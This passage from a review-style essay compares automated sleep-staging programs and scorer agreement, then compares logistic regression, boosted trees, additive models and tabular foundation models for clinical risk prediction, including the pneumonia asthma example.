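The amount of training data doesn't explain the ranking. GSSC came first although it was trained on slightly fewer nights than YASA and less than a quarter as many as U-Sleep. Its training data also came from fewer collections than YASA's.

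Doctors who treat insomnia also want totals for the night, such as how long the patient took to fall asleep, lay awake after that and slept overall. Hanif and colleagues compared each program's totals with the technician's using *R*², the share of the variation between patients that the two sets of totals have in common.

For total sleep time, every program scored above 0.7, and U-Sleep was best at 0.88. For the time taken to fall asleep, STAGES was best at 0.82 and GSSC reached 0.79, but YASA scored only 0.38. For time awake after falling asleep, GSSC scored 0.82 and YASA 0.52. STAGES came fourth on macro F1 mainly because it missed much of the N3 sleep, but confusing N3 with N2 doesn't affect the estimate of when a patient fell asleep. A hospital that mostly needs to know how long patients take to fall asleep might therefore rank the programs differently.

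*R*² can also hide a constant error. A program that added 20 minutes to every patient's figure could still have an *R*² of 1. Hanif and colleagues report that U-Sleep, Luna and YASA tended to overestimate the time taken to fall asleep, although they write in their discussion that U-Sleep often severely underestimated it.

### Why did the tree programs miss REM sleep?

REM accounts for more than half of GSSC's lead over each of the tree programs. If we average only the other four stages, Luna scores 0.58, almost the same as U-Sleep's 0.59, and YASA (0.56) moves ahead of STAGES (0.51).

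For Luna, the likely reason is that it has no eye or chin channel. Its REM score therefore can't show how well boosted trees would do with the signals that U-Sleep and STAGES require.

The paper lists the eye and chin channels as optional for YASA, but its main text doesn't specify which channels YASA received.

If YASA had only EEG, it was at a disadvantage, but that alone would not normally lower its REM score to 0.35. In Vallat and Walker's internal test, YASA's median accuracy was 85.1% with one EEG channel and 87.5% with the full version. *The Potential of Ensemble‐Based Automated Sleep Staging on Single‐Channel EEG Signal* (Salfi, Corigliano and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 87.6% for REM when YASA used a single headband channel. However, the electrode was on the forehead, where it picks up more eye movement than a central electrode does, and the participants were healthy young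 adults.

If YASA did have an eye channel, the recording equipment may have caused its errors. YASA's most important feature is the total power of that channel, which depends on the size of the signal in microvolts, and Vallat and Walker warn that YASA may fail on rescaled data. Nearly all the insomnia recordings came from one device, the Nox A1, which Hanif and colleagues think is probably missing from the older collections that the programs trained on. A difference in how that device records the eyes could make YASA worse at scoring REM with little effect on N3, which depends on the EEG. This is only a guess, but anyone with the recordings could test it by running YASA with and without the eye channel.

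The patients' sleep may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues tested YASA with all three signals on healthy young adults. On average, it found 86.7% of REM epochs on the first night in the laboratory and 82.7% on later nights with nine hours in bed. When the same people had only five and a half hours in bed, that average fell to 71.9%, and YASA labeled about a fifth of REM epochs as N2.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a shorter night gives YASA fewer chances to average out its mistakes. That would make the results more variable, but it wouldn't explain why they were worse on average. A more plausible reason is that YASA expresses many of its features as differences from the night's average. On the short nights, N3 filled 31% of the recording instead of 20%, which shifts that average and so changes the feature values for the same REM epoch. Hours of lying awake, which are common in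 people with insomnia, would also shift it.

A hospital could fix some of these possible problems without giving up boosted trees, by adding an eye channel or correcting the scale of the signal.

### One technician and one device

All the programs with scores on both datasets did worse on the insomnia patients than on the Dreem nights. GSSC's macro F1 was 0.82 on the healthy Dreem adults, 0.80 on the apnea patients and 0.66 on the insomnia patients. YASA's scores for the same groups were 0.79, 0.74 and 0.52.

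Insomnia itself could be lowering the scores, but the evidence is mixed. Of the 904 patients, 214 had a normal recording by the usual criteria, meaning that they fell asleep within 30 minutes, were awake for less than 30 minutes afterwards and didn't wake much too early. The programs did no better on these patients than on the other 690. But every program tended to score lower as time awake increased, although the trend wasn't significant for GSSC.

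The technician's scoring habits probably explain part of the drop. U-Sleep found 43% of the technician's N1 epochs, but its F1 for N1 was only 0.22, which implies a precision of roughly 15% (approximate because the F1 is an average over patients). The technician therefore gave most of U-Sleep's N1 epochs a different label, which suggests that this technician used N1 sparingly. U-Sleep also labeled half of the technician's N3 epochs as N2, and STAGES did so for 64%. A technician who accepts slightly smaller or fewer slow waves as N3 would produce this pattern.

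Even with good labels, a program scores lower when it is compared with a single technician than with a consensus. *SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of a group of networks with both kinds of label on the healthy Dreem nights. The kappa was 0.89 against the consensus and 0.75 to 0.82 against the individual technicians.

Scoring by a different technician could therefore change how the programs rank on N3, where Luna may have done well partly because it assigned that stage more readily. Differences between technicians are less likely to explain the REM results, because technicians agree more on REM than on any other stage.

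### Training on one study or many

Hanif and colleagues compared programs that were already trained, each on its own data. Dei Rossi and colleagues instead trained three networks on the same recordings: U-Sleep, DeepResNet (a CNN with a recurrent layer) and SleepTransformer, which uses attention to combine information across the night. They had up to 27,494 recordings from 17 collections, divided into training, validation and test sets. They trained three versions of each network, one using EEG, one using eye channels and one using both. For external testing, they used seven other datasets, including Dreem and 8,410 recordings from routine care at the university hospital in Bern.

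To find out how much the variety of the training data matters, they also trained an EEG-only SleepTransformer on a single collection, the Sleep Heart Health Study. That collection has 8,444 recordings, far more than the developers of YASA or GSSC used. These are the average macro F1 scores:

| Test recordings | Trained on one collection | Trained on all 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep Heart Health Study (held-out nights) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
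| Bern hospital | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Sleep-EDF, 78 people | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Dreem, healthy | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Dreem, apnea | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Average of all seven external datasets | 0.50 | 0.71 |

On the Dreem apnea nights, the network with narrow training had a kappa of −0.04, so it did no better than guessing. The Dreem signals must have differed in some way from those in its training data. The patients' condition can't be the main reason, since the same network reached a kappa of 0.62 in Bern, where the patients had every kind of sleep disorder.

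YASA's medians on the Dreem nights were 0.79 and 0.74. The two papers averaged their results differently and used different channels, but that can't explain so large a gap. A hospital would have done much better with boosted trees trained on seven collections than with a modern network trained on one.

Neural networks, like tree-based models, can do very badly on a single sleep stage in a new dataset. Training on all 17 collections helped a great deal, but SleepTransformer's F1 for REM was still only 0.34 on the Dreem apnea nights, about as bad as YASA's in the insomnia patients. Its F1 for REM was 0.83 on the healthy Dreem nights and 0.85 in Bern. DeepResNet, which had the same training and also used only EEG, scored 0.87 for REM on the apnea nights.

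Dei Rossi and colleagues guard against such failures by averaging the probabilities from all the networks and versions. The combined model had a higher median macro F1 than a single network in 94.9% of comparisons. Its macro F1 averaged 77.5% on held-out nights from the 17 training collections and 76.2% on the seven external datasets. They also trained a second combined model without the collections added to the archive since 2022. The first model, trained on more collections, did better on five of the seven external datasets and slightly worse on the collections that both models had trained on.

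Even the combined model made systematic errors in Bern. For a 50-year-old woman without apnea or leg movements, the statistical analysis estimates that it scored about 23 minutes too little N3, 28 minutes too little N1 and 37 minutes too much N2. (The paper describes N1 as too high in its text, but its table has the opposite sign, and only the table fits the error in total sleep time.) Scores fell further in patients with more apnea and in the youngest and oldest patients, and no network was consistently the least biased.

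Programs trained on varied data are still less accurate for patients with some disorders. Before retraining, U-Sleep's kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.66 in people with Parkinson's disease or REM sleep behavior disorder, in which sleepers act out their dreams.

### A headband at home

Salfi and colleagues tested YASA and the three SLEEPYLAND networks on a device that none of the four had trained on. Ten healthy young adults slept at home wearing both a commercial headband and standard PSG electrodes, which produced 35 usable nights. Two technicians scored the PSG and settled their disagreements together. The programs received only one forehead channel from the headband.

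The headband normally measures the voltage between two points on the forehead, but the training recordings mostly used a reference electrode behind the ear. To suit the programs, the researchers moved the headband's reference behind the ear. They also fitted the electrodes themselves, so the results may not apply to the headband as sold.

| | YASA | U-Sleep | SleepTransformer | DeepResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
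| Accuracy | 84.3% | 87.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| F1, Wake | 75.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| F1, N1 | 34.2% | 52.3% | 49.0% | 54.9% |
| F1, N2 | 84.1% | 86.1% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| F1, N3 | 89.4% | 85.7% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| F1, REM | 87.6% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 93.8% |

YASA was three to four points less accurate than the networks. The plain average of its stage scores was 74.2%, six to eight points lower than theirs, mainly because it scored lower on N1 and Wake. It had the highest score of the four on N3.

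All four programs had the same input here, so extra channels can't explain the networks' lead. But their training differed, because Dei Rossi and colleagues had retrained the networks for single-channel use on the full set of collections, while YASA kept its original training. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because there were only ten people, all of them healthy.

### How much of the gap is due to the trees?

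Boosted trees trail neural networks by more in external tests than in internal ones. When Van Der Donckt and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets, boosting trailed the best network by at most three points of macro F1. In external tests, YASA trailed U-Sleep by more than four points on Dreem and by ten on the insomnia patients. GSSC beat YASA by 14 points on the same patients.

Part of the performance gap comes from differences in input channels and training data. On Dreem, U-Sleep had more channels than YASA, and on the headband the networks had far more training data. In the insomnia study, Luna had no eye channel, and YASA may not have had one either.

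I would not put the whole gap down to such differences, though.

On the headband, all four programs read the same channel, and GSSC's results show that a network doesn't need more training nights than YASA to do well. Learned features probably handle new recordings somewhat better, at least for Wake, N1 and REM.

N3 is the exception. YASA had the highest N3 score on the headband and on the healthy Dreem nights, and Luna matched GSSC on the insomnia patients. N3's slow waves are large and easy to capture with a formula for power in a frequency band, and that formula works much the same in any hospital. The signs of N1 and REM are fainter or depend on the eye channels, so a formula chosen in advance is more likely to miss them.

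Dei Rossi and colleagues compared their combined model only with YASA's published scores. Their model's macro F1 was five points higher on the Dreem recordings of healthy people and seven points higher on those of people with apnea. A direct test would retrain YASA on the SLEEPYLAND training set, give it the same channels as the networks and run it on the same seven external datasets.

A hospital could also try retraining a model itself. According to Vallat and Walker, an ordinary laptop can train the full YASA model in a couple of hours, whereas few people have the skills or hardware to retrain a large network. Dei Rossi and colleagues have made retraining a network easier by publishing their trained ones, which a hospital can adjust to its own patients instead of starting from scratch. None of these studies measured how many locally scored nights either kind of model would need to regain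 the performance it loses in a new hospital.

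## Does disagreement between human scorers make the accuracy gap unimportant?

Every test so far counts a model as wrong when it disagrees with a technician's label, or with the majority of several technicians. Technicians also disagree with one another, and that has led to an argument that small differences between models don't matter. It has three premises:

1. Experts agree on only about 83% of epochs.
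2. No model can do meaningfully better than that, because experts supply the labels.
3. Models already reach about that level, including some that a person can read.

If all three hold, a gap of a few points between a readable model and a neural network is noise. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* calls agreement between experts "an upper bound for the automatic scoring performance". Al-Hussaini and colleagues describe SLEEPER as "comparable to human experts". Chen and colleagues compare YASA's 82.9% agreement with their technician to the 82% to 83% typical of experts.

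### How often do scorers agree?

The 83% figure comes from *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013), in which more than 2,500 scorers labeled 1,800 epochs. On average, they matched the majority's choice 82.6% of the time. Two scorers usually agree with each other less often than that, because they depart from the majority on different epochs. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten scorers from seven sleep centers labeled the same 50 nights. The average scorer matched the majority on 86.3% of epochs, but two scorers matched each other on only 79.1%, and all ten agreed on 48%.

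*Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 11 studies. The table lists its kappas alongside those from the ten scorers and those from three raters in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*.

| Stage | Meta-analysis | Ten scorers, seven centers | Three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
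| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In the meta-analysis, the overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any single stage. That can't happen within one set of labels, because the overall value is a weighted average of the stage values. The likely explanation is that the values come from different sets of studies. *Polysomnography in Transition* notes that seven of the studies reported overall agreement and only four reported agreement for single stages.

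The three raters agreed far better than the others, even on N1. Raters can agree this closely if they apply the manual in the same way, as people who work together tend to do. In the study by Nikkonen and colleagues, the three pairs of scorers who shared a workplace had the three highest kappas (0.78 to 0.85), while the lowest kappa, 0.58, came from a pair at different centers. So 83% fairly summarizes agreement across laboratories, but scorers can exceed it.

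### What label errors do to a gap

Suppose a technician's label is right on a share *q* of epochs and a model is right on a share *a*. Suppose also that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other four stages. The model then matches the label when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong stage, which has a chance of one in four:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + \frac{(1-a)(1-q)}{4}.$$

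If the labels are right 90% of the time, a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a measured accuracy of 0.855 + 0.00125, or about 85.6%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 0.81 + 0.0025, or about 81.3%. The true gap of 5 points becomes a measured gap of about 4.4 points, and any other gap would also shrink by one eighth.

Label errors lower both models' accuracy scores and narrow the gap between them, but they don't erase it. They also add some random variation, which averages out over many nights. When a small gap can't be trusted, it's usually because the test had too few patients.

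The formula also shows why a model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. Two technicians who are each right 90% of the time agree with each other on 81.3% of epochs, close to what real scorers achieve. A perfect model would agree with either of them on 90%. A model that agrees with one of them on 85.6% is already more accurate than that technician.

We can apply this to SLEEPER. The two technicians who scored ISRUC agreed on 83.0% of epochs, so if they were equally good, each was right on about 91%. SLEEPER's neural network had a measured accuracy of 82.4%, so its true accuracy would be about 90%, nearly the same as a technician's. Its decision tree, measured at 78.5%, would have a true accuracy of about 86%, or 14 errors per hundred epochs compared with 9 for a technician. The description "comparable to human experts" therefore fits the network better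 than the tree.

### When errors aren't independent

Human scorers' errors cluster on difficult epochs. In *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) analyzed 95 nights from three datasets, with 6, 9 and 12 scorers. All the scorers agreed on 46%, 38% and 32% of epochs respectively. If each scorer were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would all be right on 53%, 39% and 28%. The observed agreement is lower with 6 scorers but falls more slowly as the number of scorers rises, as one would expect if some epochs are easy for everyone and scorers are close to guessing on others.

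This partly supports the noise argument. If an epoch is half N2 and half N3, it may have no correct label, and matching one technician's choice would not make a model better. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Younes and colleagues in which two technicians scored the same nights repeatedly. The study attributed 82% of the disagreements to truly equivocal epochs and only a few to mistakes or personal bias. Researchers could estimate how much of a gap between two models is real by counting only the errors on epochs that every scorer labeled the same way.

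A different problem arises when a model shares the errors of the technician who grades it. Suppose the model with a true accuracy of 90% was trained on this technician's labels and copies half of the technician's errors. The technician is wrong on 10% of epochs. The model makes the same error on 5% and is wrong by itself on another 5%, so the two agree on 90% of epochs. The better model, whose errors are independent of the technician's, still scores 85.6% and so appears to be worse.

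In *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), a second scorer relabeled 31 nights from a study of Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behavior disorder without seeing the first scorer's labels. The two scorers had a mean kappa of 0.54. A version of U-Sleep adapted to the site had a mean kappa of 0.59 with the first scorer and 0.58 with the second, so it showed little sign of favoring either overall. On N3, however, the model agreed with the first scorer significantly more than the second scorer did, which could mean that it had learned the first scorer's habits. The low kappas don't represent typical nights, because the researchers chose 21 of the nights for disagreement between the model and the first scorer.

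In the external tests, the neural networks' lead over simpler models showed no sign of shrinking on recordings from a new laboratory. It should have shrunk if the networks did better on the original laboratory's labels because their greater flexibility let them copy more of its technicians' scoring habits.

### Models against individual experts

A majority vote removes many individual errors. If five scorers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three are right on 99% of epochs. The real figure must be lower because scorers find the same epochs difficult. Even so, a consensus label gives a much better test of whether a model can outperform one expert.

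Vallat and Walker compared each of the five technicians who scored the Dreem recordings with a consensus of the other four, so that no technician's own vote counted towards the consensus. Dei Rossi and colleagues did the same. These are the macro F1 scores for YASA and for SOMNUS, the combined network model from SLEEPYLAND. The first two rows are medians over nights and the last two are averages.

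| | Healthy adults | Apnea patients |
|---|---|---|
| Five technicians, lowest to highest median | 73.0%–80.0% | 68.3%–76.2% |
| YASA | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Five technicians, lowest to highest average | 73.7%–80.8% | 70.6%–75.9% |
| SOMNUS | 85.2% | 80.2% |

YASA performed about as well as a typical technician. In healthy adults, its median accuracy of 86.6% was within half a percentage point of four of the technicians' medians and well above the fifth's. In the patients, it scored higher than four of the five technicians on N3 but lower than all five on Wake. With so few nights, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that YASA and the technicians are equally good.

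SOMNUS beat the best technician by more than four points in both healthy adults and patients, and both differences were significant. By stage, its lead was significant for Wake and N2 in healthy adults and for N1, N2 and REM in patients.

Part of this lead may come from the scoring method. Dei Rossi and colleagues compared SOMNUS with the consensus of the four most reliable technicians. When they graded one of those four, they replaced that person in the consensus with the least reliable technician. They therefore graded the technicians against a slightly noisier consensus than the one they used for SOMNUS.

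Bakker and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out one scorer at a time and comparing both that scorer and their program, Somnolyzer, with the vote of the remaining scorers. Somnolyzer still did better, with kappas of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.75 on the three datasets, against 0.69, 0.67 and 0.67 for the average scorer. It beat every scorer on about half of the nights (the paper gives both 47% and 57%). Six of the nine authors worked for Philips, which makes Somnolyzer, but the result agrees with SOMNUS's.

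A model can outperform the individual technicians who labeled its training data because it learns from many of them. If one technician labels N3 more readily than another, a model trained on both will tend to fall in between, close to the majority vote. "Better than an expert" here means closer to what a group of experts would decide, which isn't necessarily a more accurate description of brain activity.

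Automated staging can therefore be measurably more accurate than a single expert, and a clinic that settles for expert-level performance gives up that extra accuracy. Somnolyzer reaches this higher level without learning features from the raw signal. Its inputs are based on the features technicians use, but a recurrent network combines them, so a person still can't follow the calculation.

### A model of each scorer

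A majority vote treats all scorers as equally reliable on every stage. Hoseini and colleagues tried to improve on this by modeling each of the five Dreem technicians separately. For each technician, they trained a random forest to predict the technician's labels from 60 features of the EEG and chin signals, then compared the predictions with those labels in a confusion matrix.

Each matrix turns a technician's vote into a set of weights. For example, if a technician had said N1 in 50% of the cases where their forest predicts N1, and N2 in 30%, their vote for N1 adds 0.5 to the total for N1 and 0.3 to the total for N2. If three technicians with these weights vote N1, and two others vote N2 with weights of 0.9 for N2 and 0.05 for N1, the totals are 1.6 for N1 and 2.7 for N2. The new label is therefore N2, although most of the technicians voted N1.

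A new random forest, trained and tested on each kind of label, had these accuracies:

| Labels | Healthy adults | Apnea patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best single technician | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| Consensus supplied with the dataset | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| Weighted by technician and stage | 86.1% | 86.0% |

Hoseini and colleagues conclude that their labels are more reliable, but their test is partly circular. The weights depend on what a random forest can predict from the 60 features, and the final test uses the same features and the same type of model, so the new labels may simply be easier to predict. The confusion matrices also don't separate the forest's errors from the technician's, so a forest that is bad at finding N1 will reduce the weight of a technician who is good at it. In healthy adults, the F1 for N1 was lower with the new labels than with the ordinary consensus (31.9% against 34.3%).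 A fairer test would check the new labels against technicians whose votes weren't used to make them.

### Which errors matter to a patient?

Accuracy counts every wrong epoch equally, but doctors mostly use totals and times from the whole night. Confusing N2 with N3 (deep sleep) changes only the minutes spent in each, and human scorers disagree widely about N3. Over the 50 nights that Nikkonen and colleagues studied, one scorer found an average of 53 minutes of N3 per night and another found 127. A difference of a few points between two models on N3 matters little compared with that disagreement.

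Total sleep time varies less, but it can affect a diagnosis of sleep apnea. Doctors grade apnea by the number of breathing events per hour of sleep, and 15 per hour separates mild from moderate. The scorer who found the least sleep averaged 410 minutes a night, and the one who found the most averaged 447. For a patient with 105 events, the first figure gives 15.4 events per hour (moderate) and the second gives 14.1 (mild).

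This matters only for patients near a threshold, and counting the breathing events is a larger source of error. *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* reports a kappa of at most 0.32 when several scorers marked events second by second. For a clinic that mainly diagnoses apnea, losing a few points of staging accuracy is unlikely to be the largest source of error.

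Sleep onset is more sensitive to scoring errors because it depends on a few epochs at the border between Wake and N1. The last Wake epoch before sleep was among the hardest for scorers in the American program. The insomnia study by Hanif and colleagues classed a recording as abnormal if the patient took more than 30 minutes to fall asleep. If a patient enters N1 after 27 minutes and N2 after 32, a model that labels those five minutes of N1 as Wake turns a normal result into an abnormal one, even if those ten epochs, about 1% of the night, are its only errors. If it labels the same ten epochs N2 instead, its accuracy is the same but the time of sleep onset is correct.

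REM latency, the time from sleep onset to the first REM epoch, can depend on a single label. It is usually more than an hour, but in narcolepsy REM sleep may begin within 15 minutes, which is a diagnostic sign. A model that mistakes one N1 epoch for REM ten minutes after sleep onset can make a healthy person appear to have this sign, even though the error lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

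Average errors can hide such cases. For the 50-year-old woman in their Bern analysis, Dei Rossi and colleagues estimate that, on average, SOMNUS overestimates REM latency by only about two minutes and underestimates total sleep time by nine. But the estimated spread of the errors is about 43 minutes for REM latency, compared with 17 for total sleep time. A doctor who suspects narcolepsy should therefore check the first REM epochs directly, whichever model labeled them.

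Models can help by flagging doubtful epochs. On the Dreem recordings, YASA was right on 93.9% of the epochs where it gave its chosen stage a probability of at least 80%, and on 64.1% of the rest. Dei Rossi and colleagues used the uncertainty of SOMNUS and the disagreement among its member networks to predict where the technicians would disagree, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.82 in both groups. Logistic regression and small trees also produce probabilities, so a readable model could flag epochs the same way if its probabilities are as informative.

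The noise argument is strongest for N1 and for the border between N2 and N3, where experts disagree most. It is weak for REM, the stage on which the ten scorers agreed most. REM is also one of the stages on which models with hand-built features fell furthest behind, and differences between scorers can't plausibly account for the gap of 16 to 20 points on ISRUC. The gap matters clinically because missed REM sleep can hide signs of narcolepsy or REM sleep behavior disorder.

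## Do simple models match neural networks in other clinical prediction tasks?

Most clinical prediction starts from a table rather than a raw signal like the one used in sleep staging. The table has one row per patient and one column per measurement, such as age, blood pressure or a lab result, and the model usually estimates the chance of a single event, such as death or a return to hospital. Logistic regression on a table with 20 columns needs about 20 weights, so it is far easier to read than the sleep staging version, which has 5,240. It also loses less accuracy relative to a neural network than it does in sleep staging, and often loses none.

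### Tables of patient measurements

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning on the same clinical problem. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. The machine learning methods included single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and several others.

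The studies contained 282 comparisons of ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The reviewers counted a comparison as having a low risk of bias if the validation was sound and both models had the same predictors, variable selection method, treatment of continuous measurements and correction for rare outcomes. The average difference was zero in the 145 comparisons that met these criteria, while machine learning scored higher on average in the other 137.

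The review measures differences in the logit of the AUC, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The 95% range for the sound comparisons was −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, this range puts the average AUC for machine learning between 0.77 and 0.83, so a small benefit is possible. The difference of 0.34 in the weaker comparisons would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85. A common fault was to tune a model or choose its variables using all the data, including the test patients. Flexible models have more settings to tune, so they probably gain more from this mistake.

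The review supports logistic regression rather than readable models in general, because single trees did worse than the other machine learning methods. The networks were small, with one hidden layer in 22 of the 26 studies that used them. The review also excluded models that make predictions from individual images or signals.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still take their main numbers from the 2019 review. They argue that logistic regression suits clinical tables because these tend to be small and noisy, with a few well-chosen predictors whose effects are roughly linear. Flexible models need more data, and one study they cite found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression.

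Tabular foundation models are designed to remove that handicap. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network trained once on millions of simulated tables. A hospital gives it a table of past patients and a new patient's data, and it estimates the new patient's risk without further training.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, compared ten models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. These are the AUCs on four of them:

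| Prediction | Patients | Measurements | Logistic regression | Boosting (CatBoost) | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 16 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from lab tests | 289 | 17 | 0.831 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Adenomyosis (a disease of the womb) | 1,192 | 27 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Blood clots in intensive care | 789 | 86 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

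Logistic regression tied on the ultrasound data but was 0.08 behind on blood clots, so a hospital can't assume the method will match a network just because the data come in a table. But TabNet, another neural network for tables, did worse than guessing on the stroke lab tests, with an AUC of 0.350. The comparison put TabNet at a disadvantage, though, because Wu and colleagues tuned the older models and left most of the networks on default or recommended settings.

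TabPFN did less well on larger datasets. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested version 2.5 on 12 tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best of 12 established models on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. Choosing the best of 12 after seeing the results gives the established models a slight advantage. The best established model was a boosting program on 11 tasks and a random forest on the other. Logistic regression and a single decision tree were also among the 12, but neither came first on any task.

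TabPFN now has newer versions and competitors. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight foundation models on 171 datasets, eight of them clinical. They replaced half of the layers in one model, TabFM, with a single linear step, and it still outperformed tuned boosted trees. They also cut TabPFN-3 down to one of its main processing blocks, and its AUC on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records, fell by only 0.009. Prediction on many tables evidently needs much less computation than these networks perform, but even the shortened network is far too large for a person to read.

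Results for single diseases vary more. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.822 and logistic regression 0.728 with the same ten predictors, in a small group of patients. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies of coronary artery disease, found machine learning 0.09 ahead, but results varied widely between studies. A "traditional approach" may also be an old risk score, and a model that beats one wouldn't necessarily beat a logistic regression fitted to the same patients. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The range for machine learning was much wider (0.65 to 0.98), and the models were not all tested on the same patients.

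As in sleep staging, the models' ranking can change at a new site. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports that TabPFN scored higher than boosted trees in the internal test (0.964 against 0.890) and lower in the external test (0.858 against 0.912), although the external estimates were imprecise.

### Are the predicted risks correct?

A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. AUC doesn't measure calibration. A model that doubled every patient's predicted risk would rank patients in the same order and so have the same AUC, but doctors who used it would treat too many people. Of the 71 studies in the 2019 review, 56 didn't address calibration.

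Calibration is hard to measure on real patients because nobody knows a patient's true risk, only whether the event happened. Ebrahim (2026) avoided this problem in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* by simulating patients with known risks. The simulations varied the number of patients, the event rate and whether the predictors had linear effects. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, TabPFN-3.5 was as well calibrated as a form of logistic regression adapted to rare events. In the other four, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, TabPFN was better calibrated.

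"As well calibrated" is a loose standard here. The margin for counting models as equal was so wide that in 12 of the 48 scenarios even a perfect model would have counted as only equal to logistic regression. Ebrahim also ran 1,000 randomly drawn designs. The foundation models were better calibrated by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of them and worse by that much in none, so they seem to have a real advantage, especially with few patients and rare events. On real data, none of the models worked well in a population where the event was rarer or more common than in the original data. Adjusting them on 500 local patients largely fixed this.

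### Curves instead of weights

Logistic regression gives age a single weight, so each extra year adds the same amount to the risk score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve. It still adds up one contribution per measurement, so a person can look at each curve separately.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used such a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They also let it include a few pairs of measurements that act together, each of which a reader can view as a heat map:

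$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here *p* is the risk of death, *β*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline, each *f*<sub>j</sub> is a curve and each *f*<sub>ij</sub> is a heat map. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is at least −0.85, so the risk is at least 1 / (1 + e<sup>0.85</sup>), or about 30%.

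The pneumonia data had 14,199 patients and 46 measurements. Caruana and colleagues also predicted readmission within 30 days, with nearly 200,000 patients for training and 3,956 measurements. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
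| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. Neither comparison includes a new neural network, but according to the paper, networks from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That would put them at about 0.86, level with the additive model.

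The additive model did better than logistic regression on pneumonia mostly because it fitted curves to the continuous measurements. Medical experts had divided each of these measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When the additive model had to use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Curves need enough data, though. In Ebrahim's simulations with only 200 patients, an additive model had the worst calibration of all the methods.

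Size also affects how readable these models are. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which a doctor could look through in one sitting. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues read it one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays, followed by high doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

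### Why did asthma seem to lower the risk of death?

The pneumonia project began in the 1990s to find out which patients could safely be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On another of the project's datasets, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learns written rules had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

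The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care there lowered their death rate below that of the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that was keeping these patients alive.

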